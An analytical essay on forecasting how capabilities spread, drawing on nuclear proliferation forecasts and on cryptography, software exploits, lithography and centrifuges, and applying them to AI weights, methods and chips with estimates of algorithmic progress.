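McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, did consider motive. In a 1963 memorandum to President Kennedy, he rated the motivation to build nuclear weapons as high in China, moderate to high in Israel, moderate in West Germany, and low or unclear in Sweden, India, Australia, Japan and South Africa. He warned that many more countries might follow because the cost of producing weapons would fall "by a factor of 2 to 5". By 1973, when his forecast period ended, only China and Israel, the two he had rated highest, had the bomb. India tested one in 1974, and South Africa later built six. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never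 built any.

A month after the memorandum, Kennedy gave his larger figure at a press conference and, according to Yusuf, did not distinguish between countries by motive. Yusuf thinks this heightened the alarm among independent experts. The public heard the number of countries but not McNamara's ratings of them, which were the stronger part of his forecast.

Each new test made forecasters more pessimistic about other countries. In 1962 the British scholars Leonard Beaton and John Maddox argued that many countries could build a bomb but that the right incentives would deter them. China tested one in 1964, and by 1966 Beaton was predicting eight more nuclear states by 1985 and another 16 by 1995. Of the 24 countries he named, only Pakistan and South Africa built bombs. US intelligence grew more pessimistic in the same way a decade later. In 1966 its analysts judged that only India was in a position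 to develop nuclear weapons in the next several years. They were right about India, but it tested a bomb seven years later than they expected. In 1975, the year after that test, the CIA listed ten more candidates. India's test showed that a poor country could build a bomb, but it was little evidence of whether Spain or Argentina wanted one.

### Right about China's date, wrong about its route

A nuclear bomb needs material that can sustain a chain reaction, either plutonium, which is made in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, in which engineers have concentrated the rare form of the metal that splits easily. All the American estimates assumed that China's first device would use plutonium. In 1963 the CIA expected China to have enriched uranium ready for use by 1966 at the earliest, and more probably in 1968 or 1969. China's first test, in 1964, used enriched uranium.

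American forecasts of when China would first test a nuclear weapon moved back and forth. In 1957 analysts expected a test after 1967. By 1960 they expected one between 1962 and 1964, which was right. In 1962 they thought technical trouble and the loss of Soviet aid might delay the test by several years beyond 1963. In July 1963 they warned that it could come within the year.

The 1960 and 1963 estimates were therefore good on the date but wrong about how China would make its bomb. If asked in 1963 whether China would test a uranium bomb by the end of 1964, the analysts would have confidently said no. They had given uranium almost no probability, and they were lucky that the question people cared about did not specify the material. When a capability can arrive by several routes, a forecaster who studies only the most visible one should add some probability for the rest.

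### Why so many able countries abstained

Yusuf argues that forecasters went wrong mainly by treating the ability to build a bomb as an intention to build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, made this assumption in March 1960, when he wrote that so far "no country has resisted the temptation" once it was physically able to make atomic weapons. His claim was doubtful even then, because Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, by Beaton and Maddox's 1962 estimate, and had not built one. Their table of ten countries is unusual in listing ability and attitude separately.

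| Country | Able to build a bomb by | Attitude in 1962 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1957 | Hostile to a national force | No bomb |
| India | 1963–65 | Creating an option, though opinion was hostile | Tested in 1974 |
| China | 1963–65 | In favour | Tested in 1964 |
| Germany | 1965 | In favour, through an arrangement with allies | No bomb |
| Italy | 1966 | Allied arrangements only | No bomb |
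| Japan | 1966 | Hostile to nuclear weapons | No bomb |
| Sweden | 1969 | Hostile, but in dispute | No bomb |
| Israel | 1968–71 | Creating an option | Undeclared bomb by about 1967 |
| Switzerland | 1970 | Hostile, but in dispute | No bomb |
| Australia | 1971 | Uncertain | No bomb |

The dates when countries would be able to build a bomb do little to identify the ones that went ahead. Countries' attitudes towards building one are a much better guide. China was in favour, India and Israel were creating the option, and all three ended up with bombs. But this pattern is easier to see now than it was in 1962. Beaton and Maddox cited India and Israel as countries that had chosen to abstain, and predicted that the trend towards abstaining would continue.

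Many of the countries that abstained had an ally that had promised to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Yusuf considers these security guarantees one of the most important influences on the pace of proliferation. In 1960, US analysts were already arguing that European countries would resist building their own weapons as long as American guarantees remained credible. A ranking by industrial strength leaves out these guarantees, so it makes West Germany and Japan look like obvious candidates to build nuclear weapons.

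But security guarantees don't fully explain which countries build nuclear weapons. Pelopidas points out that Britain and France built them despite having a guarantee, while Libya and South Africa gave up their programmes without one. Egypt is stronger evidence against the view that insecurity drives countries to the bomb. It started a military nuclear programme in the 1950s and abandoned it at the start of the 1970s. By then it had lost a war to Israel, knew more about Israel's programme and, by most of the evidence Pelopidas cites, had no guarantee from Moscow. A guarantee is a reason to lower the estimated probability that a country will build a bomb, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it will.

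The forecasts may also have failed partly because people acted on them. Yusuf thinks Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, may well have emphasized arms control because of repeated intelligence advice that agreements could slow the spread. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced the bomb, took effect in 1970. If alarm at the forecasts helped produce the treaty, Beaton's 32 nuclear states may have been a fair estimate of a world without it, though this can't be tested. But the treaty can't explain the slow pace before 1970. By then, more than half of McNamara's ten years had passed, and only two of his eight countries had the bomb.

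### Whether the word "proliferation" misled the experts

Pelopidas, a political scientist, blames part of the error on vocabulary. Experts used to speak of the "dissemination" of nuclear weapons. In April 1961 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter borrowed the word "proliferation" from biology to describe it. Cells proliferate by dividing, without anyone deciding it, and since the early twentieth century the word has also been associated with cancer. Pelopidas argues that the metaphor makes people think that weapons breed more weapons. On this view, a country that can build a bomb will do so, its neighbours will have to follow, and the number of countries with the bomb can only go up. People who hold this view remember the countries that surprised them by getting the bomb and forget those that surprised them by stopping.

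The historical record contradicts this picture. By the most pessimistic count that Pelopidas cites, 39 states had at some time engaged in nuclear activities. Ten acquired nuclear weapons and 28 gave up. More states gave up after acquiring a research reactor than before, so this large technical step did not make a bomb more likely. Leaving India aside, the number of states with nuclear weapons on their territory also fell, from ten in 1991 to six in 1996, because South Africa dismantled its bombs and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the Soviet weapons they had inherited.

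These figures slightly overstate the case. The 39 include states that may never have decided to seek a bomb, and so had no effort to give up. Among states that did try, the success rate must have been higher than ten in 39. The number of nuclear-armed states also rose, though not steadily, from one in 1945 to nine in 2011.

The evidence that the word itself caused the error is weaker, because people had already made the same error when they spoke of "dissemination". Healey made his remark and the National Planning Association published its list in 1960, the year before Wohlstetter's essay. The metaphor may have helped the mistaken idea last.

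### Forecasts that can be scored

Most of these forecasts had no probabilities attached, so all anyone can say about McNamara's eight countries is that too few of them built bombs. A forecast with a probability can be graded. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose someone in 1997 gave North Korea a 70% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years. It did, so the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it had not, the score would have been 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions.

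Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues used this score in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* to grade nuclear forecasts that were up to 25 years old. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected them from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Four of the first group and 11 of the second were specialists, based on their own descriptions of their work on nuclear weapons. Each group judged 20 countries and a single entry for terrorist and other non-state groups. Forecasters estimated how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. They answered in steps of ten percentage points and took about an hour to complete the whole list.

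By 2022 every deadline had passed, and three of the candidates had become declared nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, while India was only on the first. Five of the 42 forecasting questions at the 25-year horizon therefore had positive outcomes, a base rate of 12%.

| Horizon | Base rate | Score for always answering 0% | Score for always answering the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
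|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| All | 8% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The specialists' overall average score was 0.034 and the non-specialists' was 0.057. Both are far below the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, mostly because the events were rare. Always answering 0%, which requires no knowledge of nuclear weapons, would have scored 0.08. The two simple rules in the table are a fairer comparison, although one uses the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists clearly beat both rules at 10 and 25 years but only tied with them at five.

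The specialists' advantage came mainly from distinguishing the countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. At the 25-year horizon, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the candidates that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. The non-specialists' averages were 52% and 13%. When specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. One forecaster, for example, reasoned in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred them, and that in South Asia and North Korea nationalism was stronger than international sanctions. The forecaster put North Korea five to ten years away, and North Korea tested a bomb nine years later.

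On average, forecasters overestimated the risk of proliferation over 25 years, putting it at about 18% when the base rate was 12%, but they showed no bias over ten years. Specialists overestimated less than the others did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an alarming metaphor distorts nuclear experts' judgment. Forecasters do not always exaggerate change, either. In 1997 the same people underestimated the chances that borders would move or regions would secede. Specialists in those subjects did no better than anyone else, with an average score of 0.097 against 0.092.

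Forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. If the chance of an event is 10% in each five-year period, the chance that it happens at least once in 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than this formula requires. Starting too high and then adding too little can offset each other, so the final score may not reveal either error. Averaging several people's forecasts removed some of the noise and helped most at 25 years.

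The study is small and provides less evidence than its number of forecasts suggests. The five positive outcomes come from only three countries, two of which tested nuclear weapons within weeks of each other. The statistical test comparing specialists with non-specialists treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as independent, although the same countries appear up to six times. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its exact size. The answer scale was also too coarse for rare events. Anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to choose between 0% and 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose easy questions and that the period was calm.

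They also tested how much the result depended on the course of history. If Iran had become a nuclear state in 2008, the specialists' advantage would have grown slightly. A nuclear war would have reversed the ranking. In 1997 specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while others said 13%. None were used, so the specialists scored better. If nuclear weapons had been used by 2007, the specialists would have averaged 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year nuclear-war questions, worse than the others' 0.73. A forecaster may therefore score well on rare events only because a disaster they played down did not happen.

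### What carries over to AI

Forecasts of how AI capabilities spread also need to separate ability from intention, though the distinction matters more for some routes than for others. Most countries that could build a bomb had little use for one. An AI company that can match the best model can sell its own, so companies able to replicate a capability usually have a strong wish to do so. McNamara expected more nuclear states because bombs would get cheaper, and Pilz, Heim and Brown expect AI capabilities to spread because training to a fixed level gets cheaper. Their argument is stronger than his because the buyers already exist.

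The nuclear forecasters' mistake is easier to repeat with open release, because publishing the weights is a decision, and a developer that could publish may prefer to charge for access. A list of companies able to train a model of Mythos Preview's class is therefore as poor a guide to who will publish one as the National Planning Association's list was to what Sweden would do. The word "diffusion", commonly used for the spread of AI, carries some of the risk that Pelopidas sees in "proliferation". It can suggest that AI spreads without anyone choosing to spread it, when weights leave a company only if somebody publishes or steals them.

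A country under American protection had less reason to build its own bomb, much as a hospital or bank with paid access to a closed model has less reason to run its own. Both arrangements depend on trust. Yusuf expects countries that see the United States as an unreliable ally to be more likely to seek their own weapons. By the same reasoning, the 2026 directive that suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave customers a reason to prefer models they can download. But access does not deter companies that want to sell a rival model, which are the most likely to replicate the capability.

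The comparison with AI fails on one point, because model weights are far easier to copy than bombs. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by the International Atomic Energy Agency's figures, and a country that gave a bomb away would have one fewer. A developer can share copies of model weights at almost no cost and keep the originals. The number of nuclear powers has therefore grown slowly, while a single open release multiplies the holders of an AI capability at once. Published weights also can't be recalled, whereas South Africa was able to dismantle its bombs and Ukraine was able to return the ones on its soil.

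For these reasons, the nuclear base rate is not a useful estimate for AI. A 12% chance over 25 years is about half a percent a year for each candidate, whereas open-weight models have typically matched leading closed ones within months. The method behind the 12% is more useful. Tetlock's team listed plausible candidates before counting how many acquired nuclear weapons. If they had included all of the world's roughly 200 states, the same three new nuclear powers would have produced a base rate below 2%, and forecasters' Brier scores would probably have improved because states such as Iceland and Fiji are easy to predict. A base rate for AI developers depends just as heavily on the list. The same single release of model weights could give a rate of one in five if the list covers frontier developers, or one in fifty if it covers AI companies.

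The Soviet Union got the bomb early, but nuclear weapons spread slowly afterwards, which also suggests forecasting the second holder separately from the tenth. The Soviet Union had the strongest motive of any country to catch up, and gave the work top priority. Most later candidates had neither as strong a motive nor the same urgency. In AI, too, a leading developer's closest rival is likely to be the one trying hardest, so a forecast based on the average lag of all followers will tend to put the second holder too late. One case is weak evidence for a general rule, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it, because the first follower to catch up is by definition faster than the average.

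## Evidence from other technologies that a few holders tried to keep

Nuclear weapons spread slowly, but a forecaster who studied only them would miss how quickly some other secrets spread. Forecasters can also easily pick cases to suit a conclusion, citing jet engines to argue that a few holders can keep a technology for a long time, or software flaws to argue that they can't. Comparing cases of slow and fast spread shows which features of a technology go with each.

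### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for instance by courier. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The receiver publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps secret the information needed to decrypt it.

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, got there first. James Ellis described the possibility in an internal report of January 1970, but he had no practical method. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, supplied one on 20 November 1973. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender turns each number C in the message into

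D = C^N mod N

which is the remainder after dividing C^N by N. Reversing this takes P and Q, and no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from a large enough N in reasonable time.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American researchers, published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, more than six years after Ellis's report. A year later three others found the method now known as RSA, which is essentially Cocks's. According to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman did not know that the British work existed, so their discovery did not depend on a leak.

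GCHQ did not disclose its work on public-key cryptography until 1997. On 16 December that year, *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (Blaze, 1997) pointed fellow cryptographers to the agency's newly public account. For two decades, outsiders measuring how long the first holder had kept the technology to itself would have counted from 1976 and found no lag. The same problem arises with AI models that a company has trained but not announced.

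### Software flaws and "nobody but us"

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign computers partly by using software flaws that it has not reported to the companies that could fix them. Keeping a flaw secret leaves American users exposed to anyone else who finds it, so officials weigh whether to disclose each one through an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. One argument for keeping a flaw secret is the "nobody but us" assumption that no rival has the skill, computing power or access to find or use it. This assumption is a forecast that a capability will stay with its holder, and in 2017 two research teams published data relevant to it.

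In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits from a private research group, covering 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stockpile over 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public and company records of reported flaws to count how often a second party reported the same flaw before the fix became public.

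| Software | Period | Serious flaws | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported 15 to 20%, based on the study's first version. The team then removed duplicates that Google's automated testing had generated and cases in which one person had reported the same flaw twice.

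The two teams measured different things. RAND studied flaws that a skilled group had chosen because they yielded working exploits, and counted a match only if somebody else made the flaw public. Herr and colleagues counted a match whenever two finders reported the same serious flaw, and many of those finders used similar automated tools. More people find the easy flaws. Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for reporting flaws, told Herr's team that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

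RAND's method of calculation may also explain part of the difference. Ablon and Bogart fitted a survival curve to the 127 exploits with suitable records and found an average life of 6.9 years. Their model assumes a constant *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. Here the rate is 1/6.9, or 14.5% a year, so the share of flaws that become public within a year of discovery is

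1 − e^(−1/6.9) = 13.5%

This is more than twice the headline figure of 5.76%, which comes from the same data, and is close to the average that Herr and colleagues found. The headline figure is a median over one-year periods, so it gives little weight to the worst years, and the rate varied widely from year to year. The survival curve is a better starting point for estimating how long a particular secret will last.

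Neither dataset includes cases where a foreign agency or criminal group finds a flaw and keeps it secret, so both studies probably understate how often a rival knows about the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND measured how often flaws become public, which isn't quite what critics of stockpiling worry about.

The NSA also lost exclusive use of its best-known exploit, EternalBlue, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. EternalBlue used a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread between computers around the world. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) cites WannaCry and the later NotPetya attack as reminders that criminals can use the same flaws as the government.

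Herr and colleagues found that only one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' release had already appeared in attacks and been fixed. They warn against reading much into so small a sample. On this evidence, the NSA may have been mostly right that others had not found the flaws it held, but it lost control of them anyway. A rediscovery rate of 6% or 13% a year does not measure the risk of theft, which needs a separate estimate.

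### Fighter aircraft

China has had strong reasons to match American fighter jets, and analysts suspect it of stealing designs for them. Gilli and Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that it still struggled because weapons have become far more complex. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany could build a big-gun battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. But a modern fighter combines so many parts that are hard to make that, in their view, imitation no longer saves time or money.

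Fighter engines are a clear example of a technology that is hard to copy well. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) states that even a 0.1% probability of failure is unacceptable in the engine of a single-engine fighter such as the F-35. If that were the chance per flight, an aircraft would have an 18% chance of losing its engine at least once in 200 flights (1 − 0.999^200). A copied engine can therefore work almost every time and be useless. China's J-15 fighter suffered from engine problems.

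Stolen drawings help less than one might expect because much of the knowledge needed is *tacit*, meaning that engineers have learned it by practice and never written it down. Former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, quoted by Gilli and Gilli in War on the Rocks, wrote that what cannot be written down "can hardly be stolen."

*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) replied that export controls, patents and treaties also slow the spread of weapons, and that the two scholars say little about the arms trade. If complexity alone kept China behind, American policy made little difference, but if controls also held it back, the lead could shrink when they lapse. China faced both complexity and controls, so its record alone can't show how much each contributed. The argument also dates from 2018 and 2019, so it is evidence that the lag had been long by then,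 but not that it will last.

### Machines that print the most advanced chips

Lithography machines use light to project a chip's pattern onto silicon, and a shorter wavelength allows finer detail. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. From 2018 the United States pressed the Netherlands to block their sale to China.

Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, relays a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, and former ASML engineers helped build it using parts salvaged from older machines, some of them bought at auction. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Precision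 optics were particularly difficult, since the German firm Carl Zeiss takes months to make and align the mirrors in ASML's machines.

ASML's chief executive had said that China would need "many, many years", and the prototype made that forecast look too pessimistic about China. Whether he was wrong depends on whether he meant a machine that produces light or one that makes chips. The prototype has reached the first stage, but *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) found in August 2026 that it had still not produced any chips.

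Two news reports from October 2026 give similar evidence. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) describes a light source that the Chinese start-up Landau Flint showed at a trade fair in Shanghai. The light source is one of three main components of an EUV machine. Staff at the fair estimated that series production would begin in three to five years, or 2029 to 2031. The company claims that its low-power model produces more than 15 watts and runs continuously for over 100 hours. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts and must run reliably for far longer.

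Even for the previous generation of machines, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, building one that works is a long way from producing them in volume. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported in July that China had begun producing its own advanced DUV machines. James puts the rate at five a year, compared with 130 for ASML. A forecast about lithography therefore needs to state whether it concerns a prototype, a working chip or volume production, because these may be years apart.

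### Gas centrifuges

Many countries have built gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. The slightly heavier atoms collect near the wall, so engineers can draw off gas richer in the lighter atoms that a bomb needs. The physicist Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled parts.

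By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, whereas an earlier enrichment method had used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. In 2014, such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million. Kemp studied about twenty national programmes, and by his count 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

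Those who think export controls worked can point out that the countries that caused the most alarm had foreign help. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, trace the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Even if a basic centrifuge is easy to build, these determined governments may have gone to foreign suppliers because working unaided would have taken longer. If so, controls on those suppliers could still buy time.

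Libya's experience weakens that argument, because the country obtained centrifuge equipment but never built a bomb. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says their own institutions held back Libya, and possibly Iraq. They lacked the ability to run a research programme and did not gain it by buying hardware.

The two sides are also partly talking about different machines. Kemp's claim is about the simple centrifuge of the 1960s. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* describes how Urenco, a European company, and its partners started with models that did at most one unit of separation work a year and by 2004 had models that did nearly 100. Many poor machines are enough for a state that wants one bomb a year, but a company needs good ones to sell reactor fuel. Kemp argues persuasively that controls could not keep the basic capability with a few countries permanently. But his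 cases don't show how many years the controls delayed its spread, and that delay may decide the answer to a forecast with a deadline.

### Which features go with fast spread

Information usually spreads faster than machinery because it is much easier to copy. But centrifuges reached many countries even though they are machines, and having the designs of fighter jets was not enough to build the aircraft. The amount of unwritten skill a newcomer needs explains both exceptions, so it is a better guide to how a technology spreads than whether it is information or a machine. Cocks's method needed almost none, since any mathematician who read his short note could use it. The first centrifuges needed a moderate amount, which a small team could learn. Jet engines and lithography machines depend on skills spread across many specialised teams and suppliers.

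The more parties want something, the more people look for it. Thousands of people search Chrome and Android for flaws, often for money, so it is common for two of them to find the same one. Few people were working on public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, which may be why it took years to become public. But strong demand does not make up for a shortage of skill. The Chinese state and China's largest technology companies back the country's lithography effort, yet ASML has kept its position.

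Sometimes the fact that a technology works is most of the secret. Researchers who know that a problem has a solution no longer have to wonder whether to try. Herr and colleagues describe how, after two well-known researchers had found flaws in a Microsoft security program, observers could conclude that there were more to find in the same place. Knowing that something works helps much less when the difficulty lies in execution. Everyone knows that EUV lithography works, for example, but that isn't enough to let them build the machines.

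These cases make rediscovery look more certain than it is, because a secret that nobody has rediscovered would not be on the list. The public knows about GCHQ's discovery only because outsiders repeated it and the agency later disclosed its own work. Lithography, by contrast, is still confined, so nobody can yet say how long its confinement will last.

### Where AI weights, methods and chips fall

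An AI capability depends on model weights, training methods and chips, and they differ on almost every feature.

| Feature | Model weights | Training methods | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Information | Information, much of it unpublished | Machinery |
| Unwritten skill | Moderate to run, enormous to produce | Considerable | Enormous to make, moderate to use |
| Who wants it | Rivals, governments, criminals, ordinary users | Other developers | Developers, cloud companies, governments |
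| Help from knowing it works | None in getting the weights | Considerable | Little |
| Closest case | EternalBlue | Public-key cryptography, with more tacit skill | Lithography machines |

A rival can't rediscover a model's weights the way a researcher can rediscover a software flaw, because training an equally capable model produces different weights. Once published or stolen, however, weights can spread as quickly as EternalBlue did. The effect also lasts longer, because Microsoft could fix the flaw that EternalBlue used, but nobody can recall published weights.

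Training methods are harder to classify. Once a company releases a model with a new skill, every competitor knows the skill is achievable and can test guesses against a working example, two advantages that Diffie and Hellman lacked. But some of the method is tacit knowledge that stolen documents would not contain. A developer can get it by hiring a rival's staff, as the Shenzhen laboratory presumably hoped to do when it hired former ASML engineers. Lags of four to seven months between closed and open models suggest that, among companies already working at this scale, AI methods spread much more like cryptography than like jet engines.

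Advanced chipmaking resembles the slow-spreading technologies in every feature except demand. Someone who steals a chip design still needs a factory to make the chip, and the factory needs lithography machines that China cannot yet build in quantity. Finished chips spread more easily because buyers can use them without knowing how to make them, but each chip adds only its own computing power. This is why governments that want to slow the spread of AI have concentrated on controlling chips.

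The right comparison therefore depends on what the newcomer already has. For a well-equipped rival that lacks only the method, the relevant cases are those of independent discovery, and a forecast based on jet engines would be far too slow. A country that must first learn to make its own chips is closer to China's position with lithography. But if that country obtains a finished model's weights, it needs only enough chips to run the model, and a forecast based on lithography would be years too late.

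## Estimating when rivals can build the capability themselves

To build the capability independently, a rival needs money, chips and a method that works. A first estimate of when it can afford to do so depends on how fast training costs fall and how much less it can spend than the leader did.

### How a leader stays ahead while its capabilities spread

Pilz and colleagues model the spread of capabilities with two conversions. A developer spends i dollars on computing for a training run. Chips convert the money into calculations, and algorithms convert the calculations into performance p:

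p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h gives the number of calculations i dollars buy, and f_a gives the performance a developer can get from them. Both rise over time. The computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years, and better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. Training a program to correctly classify 93% of the photographs in a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold fall each year.

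As efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). The same budget also buys more performance, so the richest developers reach capabilities that nobody had before (the *performance effect*).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency rises, the large investor becomes able to do so, then the company, and finally the individual. By then, the investor's newest models have capabilities far beyond X. A forecaster can therefore be right to predict both that nobody will overtake the leader and that everyone will soon have the capabilities the leader has today.

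The leader's advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending on that task no longer buys a noticeable lead. But the model also assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone has the same algorithms. In practice, the largest developers slow their followers down by raising spending faster, keeping their best methods secret and, in some cases, designing their own chips.

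### Turning a yearly rate into a date

Suppose a training run costs F times what a follower can spend, and the cost falls g-fold each year. After t years the cost has fallen by a factor of g^t, so the follower can afford the run when g^t = F, which gives

t = ln F / ln g

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget, F is 10. Choosing g is harder because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely.

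*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed to predict text at a fixed level of accuracy halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, which means an annual fall of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The estimate comes from a formula, fitted to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, that treats a year of better algorithms as equivalent to a larger model and more training data.

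Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked with scores from the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra computing and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had varied the size within a generation but kept the same recipe. On average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

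The highest rates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each score, it picks out the models that reached that score with less training compute than any model before them, and fits a line through them over time. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which the title rounds up.

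| Annual gain from algorithms | Source | Years until training needs a tenth of the computing | Years until it costs a tenth, if chips keep improving too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The last column also accounts for computing per dollar doubling every two years, which multiplies each rate by about 1.4. Cheaper chips make a noticeable difference at the slow rates but hardly any at the fast ones.

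### Why the estimates range from 3× to 60×

The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. The 2024 estimate covers only the main training run, and its data end in 2023. The MIRI estimate includes the large gains developers have made since then in post-training, especially by teaching models to reason at length before they answer.

MIRI also set out to measure *catch-up* progress, meaning how quickly the computing needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Distillation reduces the computing a follower needs, and MIRI deliberately includes distilled models in its estimate. The 2025 Epoch AI paper excludes identifiable distilled models from its main estimate. Its rate is therefore better suited to forecasting independent replication, while MIRI's rates suit forecasts that allow any kind of help.

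The rest is noise. In the full version of the MIRI post, the slopes for individual scores range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. One cause is that the first model to reach a score can be one that used far more computing than necessary, which makes later progress look faster. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first in the data to reach one of the scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth or so of the computing, too soon for the difference to reflect a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Removing Grok 3 and one of the Llama models lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 but leaves the median at 16, so the median is the safer figure to use.

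Critics of the post added that newer models are better tuned to public tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Both effects make the fall in training compute overstate real progress. The 2025 paper estimates k from only 12 models. With Llama 2 alone, the annual gain would be fourfold, and with Llama 3.1 alone, it would be twentyfold.

The gains may also depend on how much computing a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI's newsletter article on these experiments, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing in runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times less in runs about thirty times larger. Extending this trend to 10^23 calculations gives a reduction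 of over 20,000-fold, but that is a bold extrapolation because the largest experiments used about 10^18. If the pattern holds, small developers gain much less than large ones from the same published method, and the access effect is weaker for them than the model of Pilz and colleagues implies.

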